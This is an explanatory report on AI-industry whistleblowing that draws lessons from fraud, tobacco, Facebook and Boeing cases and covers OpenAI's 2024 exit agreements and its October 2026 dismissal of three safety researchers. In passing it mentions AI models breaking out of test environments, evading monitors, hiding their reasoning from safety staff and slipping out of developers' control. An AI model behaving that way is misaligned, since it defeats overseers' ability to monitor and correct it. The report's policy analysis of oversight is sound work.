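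The companies' answers were not very informative. Menin asked them to quantify the worst-case risk, and Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she did not know, but that a 1% chance of catastrophe would be as unacceptable as a 20% chance. When council members asked about researchers OpenAI had reportedly fired for sharing information about rogue agents, she said that she had not been involved and that the company had strong policies against retaliation, Dugan reported for The Wall Street Journal.

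One of Menin's proposals would give whistleblowers part of any fine or penalty from a violation they reported at an AI company. Coxon's September posts probably would not have earned him a reward, because he accused the companies of recklessness without identifying a law they had broken.

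## What do other industries show about whistleblowers and regulators?

AI whistleblowing is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on regulation. Researchers know more about finance and health care, and the disputes over tobacco, social media and aircraft safety are old enough to trace from the first disclosure to the law that followed. Insiders in these industries seldom exposed the biggest scandals alone. They helped most when an investigation had already begun, especially if they could point to company documents. Even with their help, Congress sometimes took 15 years to pass a law.

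### What the fraud studies found

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first exposed it. The company's own management or board did so in about a third of the cases. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, accounted for 14.5%, the media and industry regulators for 13% each, auditors for 10.5% and the SEC for 7%.

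Access to inside information made someone 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud. But when the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, that advantage was no longer statistically detectable, and the share of frauds exposed by the media rose to 24%. They concluded that gathering information stops being a barrier when the stakes are high enough. The Hugging Face breach fits this pattern, since reporters and outside investigators uncovered much of it.

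The study's main weakness is that it covers only frauds that came to light. It may also undercount employees, because a journalist who broke a story could have had a secret tip from one. The researchers credited whoever started the scandal, so they attributed the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the executive usually known as the Enron whistleblower.

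*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compares the outcomes of SEC and Justice Department actions for financial misrepresentation since 2002, with and without a related complaint from an employee. Companies paid an estimated $30.5 million in cases with a whistleblower and $8.7 million in cases without one, according to ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017). Prison sentences averaged 41.9 months with a whistleblower and 22.5 months without.

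In 135 of the 148 whistleblower cases, the employee complained after the authorities had started investigating. The employees may therefore have helped prove a case that somebody else had found. The comparison does not show that they caused the heavier penalties, because a worse fraud may also produce more whistleblowers. Most of the complaints came from a Labor Department agency that handles retaliation claims, and the researchers could not see whether the SEC or prosecutors had used them.

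The study also leaves out warnings that led to no enforcement. Call and colleagues mention Harry Markopolos, who tried for nine years to alert the SEC to Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. He later wrote that he reported his concerns five times and "no one would listen."

More recent research has tried to measure deterrence. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, examined four groups of successful lawsuits that whistleblowers brought on the government's behalf. The suits concerned false billing of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. He estimated what Medicare would have paid for each type of treatment without the lawsuits, using spending on similar care that they did not affect. The suits produced $1.9 billion in settlements, but he estimated that they saved Medicare $18.9 billion over five years as providers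 stopped making the disputed claims. He chose some of the largest successful cases, so a typical suit probably saves far less.

Philip Berger and Heemin Lee studied the reward programme that Congress created for SEC whistleblowers in 2010. They compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards with companies already subject to similar state laws. Exposure to such laws reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12–22%, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*. But nobody can count undetected fraud, so Berger and Lee relied on a score that estimates the probability of fraud from a company's accounts.

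Insiders may also draw regulators towards the kinds of misconduct that insiders can see. Jochnowitz, Singer and Birjandi, who work for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, analysed about 3,150 SEC enforcement actions from 2011 to 2025. Cases involving poor corporate records accounted for roughly 60% of the $55.8 billion in sanctions, and insider trading for about 1.2%. Bad record-keeping leaves evidence inside a company, whereas market manipulation may be visible only to someone who can compare trading across several exchanges. The SEC does not reveal which cases involved a whistleblower, so the pattern may have other causes.

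If the same is true of AI, employees will be good at revealing a suppressed test result or an ignored email. They will be less help with dangers that arise when different companies' AI agents interact, because no single employer would have the whole record.

### Jeffrey Wigand and the tobacco companies

By the early 1990s, health officials already knew, without an insider's help, that smoking was deadly. The US Surgeon General had linked it to lung cancer in 1964. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not regulate cigarettes, and its commissioner, David Kessler, had no plans to change that when he took office in 1990. When a staff member suggested regulating them, "I looked at him as if he were crazy", Kessler recalled in the Department of Justice's *United States' Written Direct Examination of Dr. David A. Kessler* (2004). Some of his officials called the idea political suicide.

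Federal law defined a drug as a product "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". The legal obstacle for the FDA was therefore proving that manufacturers intended nicotine to affect smokers, not just that it did. The best evidence of that intent was inside the companies.

Wigand was vice-president of research at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson until it fired him in March 1993. The company then sued him for discussing his severance terms with a colleague, and he settled by signing a lifelong confidentiality agreement. In April 1994 he saw tobacco executives, including his former boss Thomas Sandefur, tell Congress that nicotine was not addictive. Their testimony persuaded him to talk to the FDA, according to Frontline's *Jeffrey Wigand*. By the end of the summer he had helped the agency obtain thousands of pages of evidence that cigarettes were devices for delivering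 a drug.

Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for Brown & Williamson, was another source. He had secretly copied thousands of pages of the tobacco company's files, which reached Congress and the press that spring. Some showed that executives had known as early as 1963 that nicotine was addictive. Time's *Tobacco Blues* reported that the industry's internal documents appeared "more damning than any single witness".

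The FDA's own investigators also made important discoveries. In June 1994, FDA Commissioner David Kessler told a House subcommittee that Brown & Williamson had developed a tobacco plant called Y-1 with twice the usual nicotine and used it in cigarettes sold in the United States. DNA Plant Technology, which had worked on the plant, complained that he had distorted its role, according to BioCentury's *DNAP Contests Kessler's Accusations* (1994). In 1998, DNA Plant Technology pleaded guilty to conspiring to export tobacco seed illegally.

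Lawmakers had long debated how to warn smokers about a harmful habit. Because of this evidence, they now had to consider whether companies had designed cigarettes to keep people addicted and lied about it under oath. A federal grand jury investigated the executives for perjury, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says* reported, but prosecutors never charged them with it.

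The law changed much more slowly. In 1996 the FDA issued rules to keep cigarettes away from children, relying on its finding that manufacturers intended nicotine to act as a drug. The Supreme Court struck them down in 2000, ruling 5–4 that Congress had not given the agency authority over tobacco. Congress granted that authority in June 2009, 15 years after Wigand began helping the FDA.

State attorneys general got results sooner by suing the companies for the cost of treating smokers. Wigand gave evidence in Mississippi's case. The four largest manufacturers settled with 52 states and territories in 1998, and Bommasani and colleagues put the payments over the first 25 years at $200–240 billion. The Justice Department sued the industry for racketeering in 1999 and won in 2006. Appeals then delayed the court-ordered corrective advertisements until 2017, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered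 Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*.

Wigand had earned $300,000 a year at Brown & Williamson. By June 1997 he was teaching high-school science for $30,000, his marriage had broken down and the company was suing him again.

### Frances Haugen and Facebook

In August 2021 Senators Blumenthal and Blackburn asked Facebook for its research on how its products affected young people's mental health. Facebook answered with a six-page letter that did not include its studies. Many lawmakers already suspected that Instagram, which Facebook owned, was bad for some teenagers, but they had little evidence of what the company believed.

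Haugen, a product manager who had left Facebook that May, had copied tens of thousands of pages from its internal network. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal, the SEC and Congress. A slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." She testified before Blumenthal's Senate subcommittee on 5 October, and he compared the moment to the tobacco companies' reckoning.

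Facebook replied that the press had misread the research. It said the figure referred to girls who already had problems with body image, and that on 11 of the 12 difficulties in one survey, girls who struggled with them said Instagram made things better more often than worse. These were reasonable objections, because a survey of how teenagers feel cannot prove what Instagram did to them. But the slide showed that Facebook's own researchers had reported a problem that the company left out of its letter to the senators.

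The company also pointed out that Haugen had not worked on the research about teenagers and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. This would have badly damaged the credibility of a witness who offered only her opinion, but it mattered much less for Haugen because senators could read the documents themselves.

The disclosures had some quick effects. Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram in September, after the first newspaper reports. A group of state attorneys general announced an investigation in November, and dozens of states sued the company, by then called Meta, in October 2023.

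Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022, within months of Haugen's testimony. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended in January 2025, more than three years after she testified, and its sponsors had to reintroduce it. Opponents included civil liberties groups, which feared that it would lead platforms to censor lawful speech, and technology companies, which lobbied against it. Haugen gave senators good evidence of what Facebook knew, but that evidence did not settle how far the government should regulate what people see online.

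Britain and the European Union did pass broad laws on online platforms, and Haugen addressed both parliaments while they were considering the proposals. However, both proposals predated her disclosures, so she could help legislators strengthen or defend an existing text, whereas Congress first had to agree on what to do.

### Boeing and a regulator with its own engineers

Even a regulator with technical staff may need help from insiders to discover dangers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employs engineers and test pilots, and no new airliner can carry passengers until it approves the design. It approved the Boeing 737 MAX, but two of these planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

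In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made the system much more powerful during development, but some of the FAA officials reviewing the plane did not know this when they agreed that pilots' manuals could leave out MCAS. In January 2021 Boeing admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. A jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged.

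The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees because it did not have the staff to do it all itself. FAA engineers could understand a description of MCAS, but they depended on Boeing to tell them when the design changed.

An insider can be right about the pressure inside a company without identifying the fault that causes a disaster. Some Boeing employees were worried before the crashes. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, told the head of the 737 programme by email that exhausted workers were making mistakes and the company should consider stopping production. Boeing kept the line running. Pierson told a House committee about this in December 2019. His evidence supported the view that Boeing was putting its schedule ahead of safety, but investigators attributed the crashes mainly to MCAS and to how airlines and pilots dealt with it, not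 to errors in the factory.

The same House hearing revealed that the FAA's expertise was not enough to prevent a second MAX crash, even though its staff saw the danger. After the first crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. The FAA warned pilots and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came about three months later.

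Sometimes a regulator's own experts become whistleblowers. *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?* recounts how David Graham, an FDA safety officer, told the Senate Finance Committee about the heart risks of the painkiller Vioxx. In such cases, Congress needs an insider from the agency as well as one from the company.

The House committee investigated Boeing for 18 months and collected about 600,000 pages of records from the company, the FAA and others. It also heard from whistleblowers, but much of its best evidence came from those records. In December 2020, 21 months after the second crash, Congress passed a law that required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems and gave the agency more control over the company employees who did checks on its behalf. It was much easier to legislate quickly than it had been for tobacco because there had been two crashes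 and a regulator already existed.

Insiders seem to matter less for explaining how a product works when the regulator has good engineers. They can still reveal what managers knew, what the company changed after a review and how much pressure its staff were under. Such a regulator can also make better use of insiders because it can test their claims. If an employee of an AI company reported that a new model was evading its monitors, an agency with its own specialists could ask for the model and try to reproduce the behaviour, whereas a congressional aide would have to find someone else to do it.

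### When insiders have had an effect

Wigand, Haugen and the Boeing witnesses are famous partly because people eventually listened to them. Many other employees may have had equally good evidence and achieved nothing. Beri and Baker (2026) acknowledge this selection bias in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, whose sample contains only successful disclosures. Still, some features recur often enough in the successful cases to merit attention.

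Documents were important every time. They let Congress rely less on the insider's memory, motives and seniority, and they showed what a company knew and when. The two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring had this advantage because reporters saw their messages, but Coxon offered no records.

It also helped to have more than one witness. Wigand could explain how a cigarette company worked, Williams's papers supported him, and the FDA then found evidence of its own. But colleagues may hesitate to confirm a report even when they believe it. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models this problem in British hospitals. In his model, a colleague backs a report only if the wrongdoing seems more serious than a threshold θ\*:

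θ\* = [k + φH + Δ × s\*/(1 − s\*)] / B

Here k is the trouble of giving evidence, and φH is the harm a witness can expect when investigators look at the witness's own conduct. The share of colleagues who must support the report for management to act is s\*. Δ is what a colleague gains by having stayed silent if management rejects the report, and B is the credit for backing a report that proves right. A higher threshold means fewer people come forward.

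The formula does not include the penalty that the whistleblower suffers, so protecting whistleblowers may produce more reports without making colleagues more willing to support them. Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues who give evidence, similar to the leniency that competition authorities offer cartel members. He has not tested the model on data, but the problem could easily arise at an AI company, where the people best able to confirm that a test was unsafe may be the ones who ran it.

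The other recurring feature was an institution with the power to act on the evidence. The FDA was already investigating when Wigand came forward, and most of the employees in the study by Call and colleagues also complained after an inquiry had begun. Without that power, even a determined lawmaker may struggle. Representative Henry Waxman led the House tobacco hearings but lost his subcommittee chair when Republicans took control in January 1995. According to a statement in the Congressional Record that summer, Philip Morris had refused, with minor exceptions, to hand over documents he had requested a year earlier. Waxman had to present evidence from other sources on the House floor.

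On this evidence, an AI employee who comes forward in 2027 may accomplish more than one who did in 2024, because state attorneys general are already investigating OpenAI and House Democrats will soon have subpoena power.

### How AI is different

Most of the evidence from other industries concerns past events, so investigators could compare a company's accounts with its bank records, or an executive's testimony with an old memo. The most serious warnings about AI are forecasts, and no internal document can prove that a future system will escape human control.

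Regulators sometimes act on forecasts, and the FAA could have acted on its estimate of 15 crashes. But the FAA's analysts were working from a real crash, a known fault and records of how often the plane flew. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. AI insiders can therefore give Congress firmer evidence about the present than about the future, such as what a model did in testing, who was told and whether managers delayed its release. Lawmakers would still have to judge what those facts imply about more powerful systems.

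AI companies also have fewer legal duties to breach. Every case that Call and colleagues studied involved an alleged violation of existing law, and Leder-Luis measured savings from lawsuits over false claims for payment. Neither study shows how much a warning about lawful conduct would achieve. Wigand's evidence was so valuable to the FDA because an existing statute made the companies' intent decisive. If an employee of an AI company shows that executives knew about a danger, there may be no federal safety rule that depends on what they knew, although the new state laws are beginning to change this.

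The fraud studies drew on hundreds of companies, and part of the benefit came from deterring fraud at companies that nobody had reported. Frontier AI has only a few large developers, so researchers may not have enough cases for a similar study for many years. An employee may also have few colleagues who can confirm a specialised claim, and few other places to do the same work. But a disclosure about one company could concern a model that hundreds of millions of people use, and Congress could question every major developer about the same problem in a single hearing.

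Bommasani and colleagues use tobacco as a warning about what happens when companies know more than regulators, but caution against assuming that AI companies have the same motives. Tobacco executives denied under oath that nicotine was addictive, whereas the heads of several AI companies have said publicly that their technology could be catastrophic. Congress therefore needs insiders more to report whether the companies act on these concerns than to reveal that the concerns exist.

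## How does fear of retaliation keep employees silent?

Internal documents gave Congress some of its best evidence about tobacco, Facebook and Boeing, but an employee who has such a document must first decide that revealing it is worth the risk. At an AI company, she may stand to lose millions of dollars in shares and may not know whether any law protects her. Employees who stay quiet are hard to count because they rarely leave a record of their decision. But OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024 and its dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 show fairly clearly what they might fear.

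### Weighing the risk

In principle, an employee who notices a danger will report it if

qG + R > pC

Here G is how much the employee values the good that a report could do, q is the chance that someone acts on the report, and R is any reward she expects. C is how much retaliation would harm her, and p is the chance that she suffers it.

Employees may keep quiet because they are afraid or because they expect nobody to listen. When two OpenAI employees complained about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach, executives replied that the tests had to move quickly. A colleague who saw that reply could have kept a similar worry to herself even if she did not fear punishment.

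OpenAI wanted Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left the company in 2024, to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that he refused, even though doing so put at risk nearly $2 million in shares that had already vested.

The table shows, for three hypothetical cases, how much he would have had to value the good he might do. The $2 million is close to the real figure, but the percentages are only examples. The reward is zero in all three cases.

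| Chance of losing the shares | Expected loss | Chance that speaking does some good | What that good must be worth to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $1.6 million | 10% | More than $16 million |
| 80% | $1.6 million | 50% | More than $3.2 million |
| 10% | $200,000 | 10% | More than $2 million |

An agency known for following up on warnings would move an employee from the first case towards the second, and a law that made companies afraid to retaliate would move the employee towards the third.

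Few people make this calculation before they resign, and Kokotajlo plainly cared about more than money. The formula is more useful for groups than for individuals. When employees stand to lose more by speaking, the most determined may still do it, but some who were undecided will stay silent.

### What makes speaking expensive at an AI company

Several features of the industry raise the cost of retaliation or make it seem more likely:

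- Employees may hold much of their wealth in the company's shares, and competition for researchers has made the sums enormous. Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.
- Few companies build frontier models, so a researcher who loses a job at one of them has few other places to do the same work. Beri and Baker also describe the industry as fairly tight-knit. Someone with a reputation for disloyalty could lose friends as well as job offers.
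- Some researchers are in the United States on work visas. A worker on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.
- Confidentiality agreements can be so broad that an employee can't tell what she may say. A lawyer might advise her to say nothing, even if a court would probably side with her.
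- The law is unclear. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had realised beforehand that OpenAI's model could break out of its test environment, and who told a government body. They think it uncertain that existing law would protect her.

Retaliation can also be hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, not for her objections. She denies discriminating. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. It is also hard for outsiders to rule retaliation out, so a colleague with similar concerns has to guess why she was dismissed.

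Researchers also have some power because they are scarce. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that the best researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are nearly irreplaceable, so a company would hesitate to dismiss dozens at once. US labour law protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions, even without a formal union. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is helping employees who want to organise.

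Acting together has worked for public demands. KJZZ reported that in July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development. But the signatories did not have to reveal any secrets. An employee who discloses a damning test result that only five people have seen cannot share the risk of retaliation with a thousand colleagues.

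### The 2024 exit agreements

Other departing OpenAI employees were in the same situation as Kokotajlo. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested shares of departing employees who refused to sign the agreement, or who signed and later broke it. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, so employees who were thinking of leaving could not easily learn about the terms from people who had already left.

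OpenAI backed down after the press coverage. According to the Press Herald, Altman said the company had voided the non-disparagement terms in May, along with the provisions that let it cancel vested shares, and that it had never used those provisions.

The clause that let OpenAI cancel employees' shares could have kept people quiet even though the company never used it. An employee has to take a penalty into account as soon as she believes the company might impose it. The lack of cancelled shares therefore doesn't show that the clause had no effect.

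In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" open letter. They objected that broad confidentiality terms kept them from speaking about the dangers they saw. According to The Verge Today, they also called existing whistleblower protections insufficient because these focused on illegal activity, and wrote that some of them reasonably feared retaliation. Six withheld their names, including all four current OpenAI employees.

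The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles. A company would not forbid employees to criticise it over risks, or take away vested pay from those who did. It would give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. It would let employees discuss risks openly as long as they protected trade secrets. It would not punish anyone who published confidential information about a risk after other channels had failed.

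OpenAI had already met much of the first demand, at least on paper. The last demand was the hardest for any company to accept, because an employee might decide for herself that the other channels had failed and then publish something valuable to a rival. The signatories tried to limit this risk by agreeing that people should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one existed.

The open letter was mainly about warning the public, but that summer OpenAI whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that the company's agreements illegally restricted reports to federal regulators. They said the agreements also required employees to give up their right to the rewards that the government pays whistleblowers. If so, the agreements made reporting riskier and weakened the financial incentive to do it. OpenAI said that it had since updated its documents.

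OpenAI changed its exit terms within days of the first reports, much faster than Congress could have passed a law. But Kokotajlo depended on that publicity. Sayidali and colleagues think the law offered him little protection, and an employee whose case didn't interest journalists might have lost the money.

### What 30 famous cases can show

Beri and Baker studied how often whistleblowers in other fields suffered for speaking out. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. For each case, they spent 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields on the person, the organisation and what happened. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Government bodies account for 43% of the cases.

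| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Speaking up harmed the person's career | 43–57% |
| Fear of retaliation was a deterrent | 43–83% |
| Social pressure was a deterrent | 47–77% |
| Doubt that anyone would act was a deterrent | 40–83% |
| First report went to someone inside the organisation | 50% |
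| Last report went to someone outside it | At least 83% |

The ranges reflect gaps in the sources. Beri and Baker were sure of retaliation in 17 cases and unsure in three more, so the true share in their sample lies between 57% and 67%. They identified fear of retaliation as a deterrent in 13 cases and ruled it out in five, but could not tell in the other 12.

Social pressure and doubt that anyone would act were about as common as fear of retaliation among the deterrents identified. A ban on retaliation would do little about either, because an employee who expects her colleagues to shun her or her report to go unread may stay quiet even if her job is safe.

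Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem internally, but nearly all eventually told someone outside, which suggests that many organisations hear about a problem before any outsider does. AI insiders have behaved similarly. The two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before their warnings reached the press, and Jacob Coxon spoke to his bosses at Anthropic before he resigned.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive. Money was a motive for 27%, but only four people used legal procedures that might have paid them, so the sample does not show that rewards are ineffective. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty that results from their tip. The SEC pays 10–30%. Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI, partly because the whistleblowers may be giving up lucrative careers, unless the penalties are very large.

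Only four people in the sample tried to stay anonymous. All succeeded at first, but two were later identified against their wishes. Beri and Baker doubt that so few whistleblowers in general seek anonymity, since a case with a named hero is more likely to become famous.

A sample of famous, successful whistleblowers cannot show how many people stay silent. A study of 30 such whistleblowers in an industry would produce the same figures whether another 30 people had seen similar wrongdoing and said nothing, or another 30,000. Beri and Baker tried to collect information on the whistleblowers' colleagues who had kept quiet, but it was too sparse and imprecise to publish.

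The selection could bias the figures in both directions. If an engineer raises a problem privately and a manager fixes it, the case will never appear on a list of notable whistleblowers, so the sample may exaggerate how often people suffer for speaking up. But the sample includes only people who spoke up despite any fear they had. Those who stayed silent may well have been more afraid, in which case the sample understates how strongly fear deters people.

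The people in the sample also differ from typical AI researchers. They were 45 on average, and the median organisation had about 38,000 employees. A frontier AI company is much smaller, and its managers may need to question only a few people to find out who knew about a particular test.

Researchers could better estimate how many AI employees stay silent by confidentially surveying them about what they had seen, whether they had reported it and, if not, why. The most frightened employees might not trust the promise of confidentiality, but even a rough count would show whether more employees stayed silent out of fear or because they thought reporting would be useless.

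### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had worked on the same investigation. Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

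All three wanted companies to keep a model's chain of thought readable. This is the reasoning a model writes down as it works on a problem, which safety staff check for signs of misbehaviour. By the summer of 2026, researchers at several companies were discussing new designs that could let models reason for longer while writing less down. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal that companies not build models whose reasoning was hidden from people. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also sent a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

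On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. To find the site's source, OpenAI's security team questioned several employees and asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

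On 9 October, OpenAI said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a breach of trust more serious than they had described. In the statement, which Financial Express published in full, the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company has not published the policies or said exactly what each person did.

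The researchers say they heard three different reasons. Korbak was told that he had communicated with METR in the wrong way, but not what he had said or when, and he received nothing in writing. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property.

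Wang's case concerned an executive's email inbox, which OpenAI had given her access to for recruiting. She says she asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, but it never did. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says she told the executive within minutes. The OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang had done wrong.

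All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders or being the source for The Information. They argue that the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs. Greenblatt also says he did not leak confidential information to the site.

Neither side disputes that OpenAI assigned Korbak to work with METR, that he and Balesni used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, or that Wang opened an email that was not meant for her. They disagree about whether the messages contained anything confidential, how clear the rules were, and why OpenAI dismissed the researchers.

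Both sides could be partly right about the rules. OpenAI may well have had a clear general policy against sharing sensitive material. But it had never run an investigation like the one into Hugging Face, and Korbak and colleagues write that it was making up the procedures as it went along. An employee could have known the general policy without knowing which facts METR was entitled to hear.

The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle. Korbak calls the setting basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and many people there would agree. But investigators looking for a leak could reasonably find it suspicious, and the missing messages might have cleared the researchers. The public evidence does not establish whether OpenAI was retaliating.

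Even the researchers are not certain why OpenAI dismissed them. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual" in October. He later wrote that part of him wished the explanation were only a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

### The letter from House Democrats

On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They asked what the three fired researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, counts 11 sets of questions,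 with answers due by 13 November.

The question about other dismissals may be the most useful, because a company can find a plausible reason for any single dismissal. A list of dismissals would show whether people who raise safety concerns lose their jobs unusually often. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports Wang's allegation that she and her colleagues "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances".

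The members called the three "apparent whistleblowers". The term does not quite fit Korbak and Balesni, who both say they were doing their jobs with the company's knowledge, not exposing the company. If that is true, a law that protected only people who report misconduct might not have helped them.

No news outlet appears to have reported a reply by early December. OpenAI may have answered privately, and the members could not compel a response. California sued OpenAI in November, so a court might eventually obtain some of the same records. The state's attorney general accuses the company of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

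### How one dismissal can silence others

When a company dismisses someone, the remaining employees usually don't see the evidence behind the decision. Suppose a researcher at OpenAI thought she had a 2% chance of losing her job for speaking frankly to METR, and raised her estimate to 10% after the dismissals. If losing the job would cost her $2 million, the expected cost of a frank conversation rises from $40,000 to $200,000, even though she doesn't know why OpenAI dismissed the three employees.

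A dismissal with a clear explanation should do less damage. If OpenAI had published the rule and described how each person broke it, a researcher who had followed it could have left her estimate at 2%. A vague explanation can frighten careful employees too, even when the company has good reasons for saying little. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and a detailed public accusation could be unfair to the people involved or lead to a lawsuit.

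The researchers believe this has already happened. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outside organisations or to raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". Both are parties to the dispute, and they were reporting their colleagues' fears second-hand. But frightened people would be unlikely to confirm those fears by name, so the lack of named witnesses is only weak evidence against the claim.

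Some employees spoke to the press despite the dismissals. In November the news site Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic were struggling to control unreleased models. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, the employees among these sources feared that company leaders would put profit before safety. The report did not name them. Casar responded that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly.

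If employees come to fear official channels but still trust reporters, a company that wanted fewer leaks may get more. The leaked information would also be harder to use. METR can check an employee's claim against the company's logs, but a member of Congress who reads an anonymous quotation cannot ask the source a follow-up question.

### Secrets worth guarding

AI companies do have secrets to protect. On 30 September, the day before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, someone found a recording device in one of the company's executive conference rooms. The FBI later arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). No court has yet decided whether he did it, and nobody has suggested that he was connected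 to the three researchers. But the case shows why a security team might have taken a suspected leak very seriously that week.

Secrecy about model designs can also help safety. If OpenAI had found a way to make models more capable by hiding more of their reasoning, a leak could encourage rivals to copy it. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called The Information's report confused, but he too worried about an industry race to build models that nobody can monitor, a concern Korbak and colleagues share.

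Safety advocates have often asked for tighter security. In 2024 William Saunders told the Senate that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen the company's best models. The obvious remedies include restricting access, recording who opens each file and investigating unusual activity. But a company can use the records it keeps to catch thieves to identify a tester who copied an alarming result for a senator.

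A company can reduce this conflict by telling employees in advance what they may share. When Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, it said its own employees should share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architectures. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules of this kind.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are clearer than the summer's improvised arrangements, but more restrictive than many researchers had hoped. In September Altman had promised to give evaluators access like an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to, and that Transluce may talk only to researchers OpenAI has approved.

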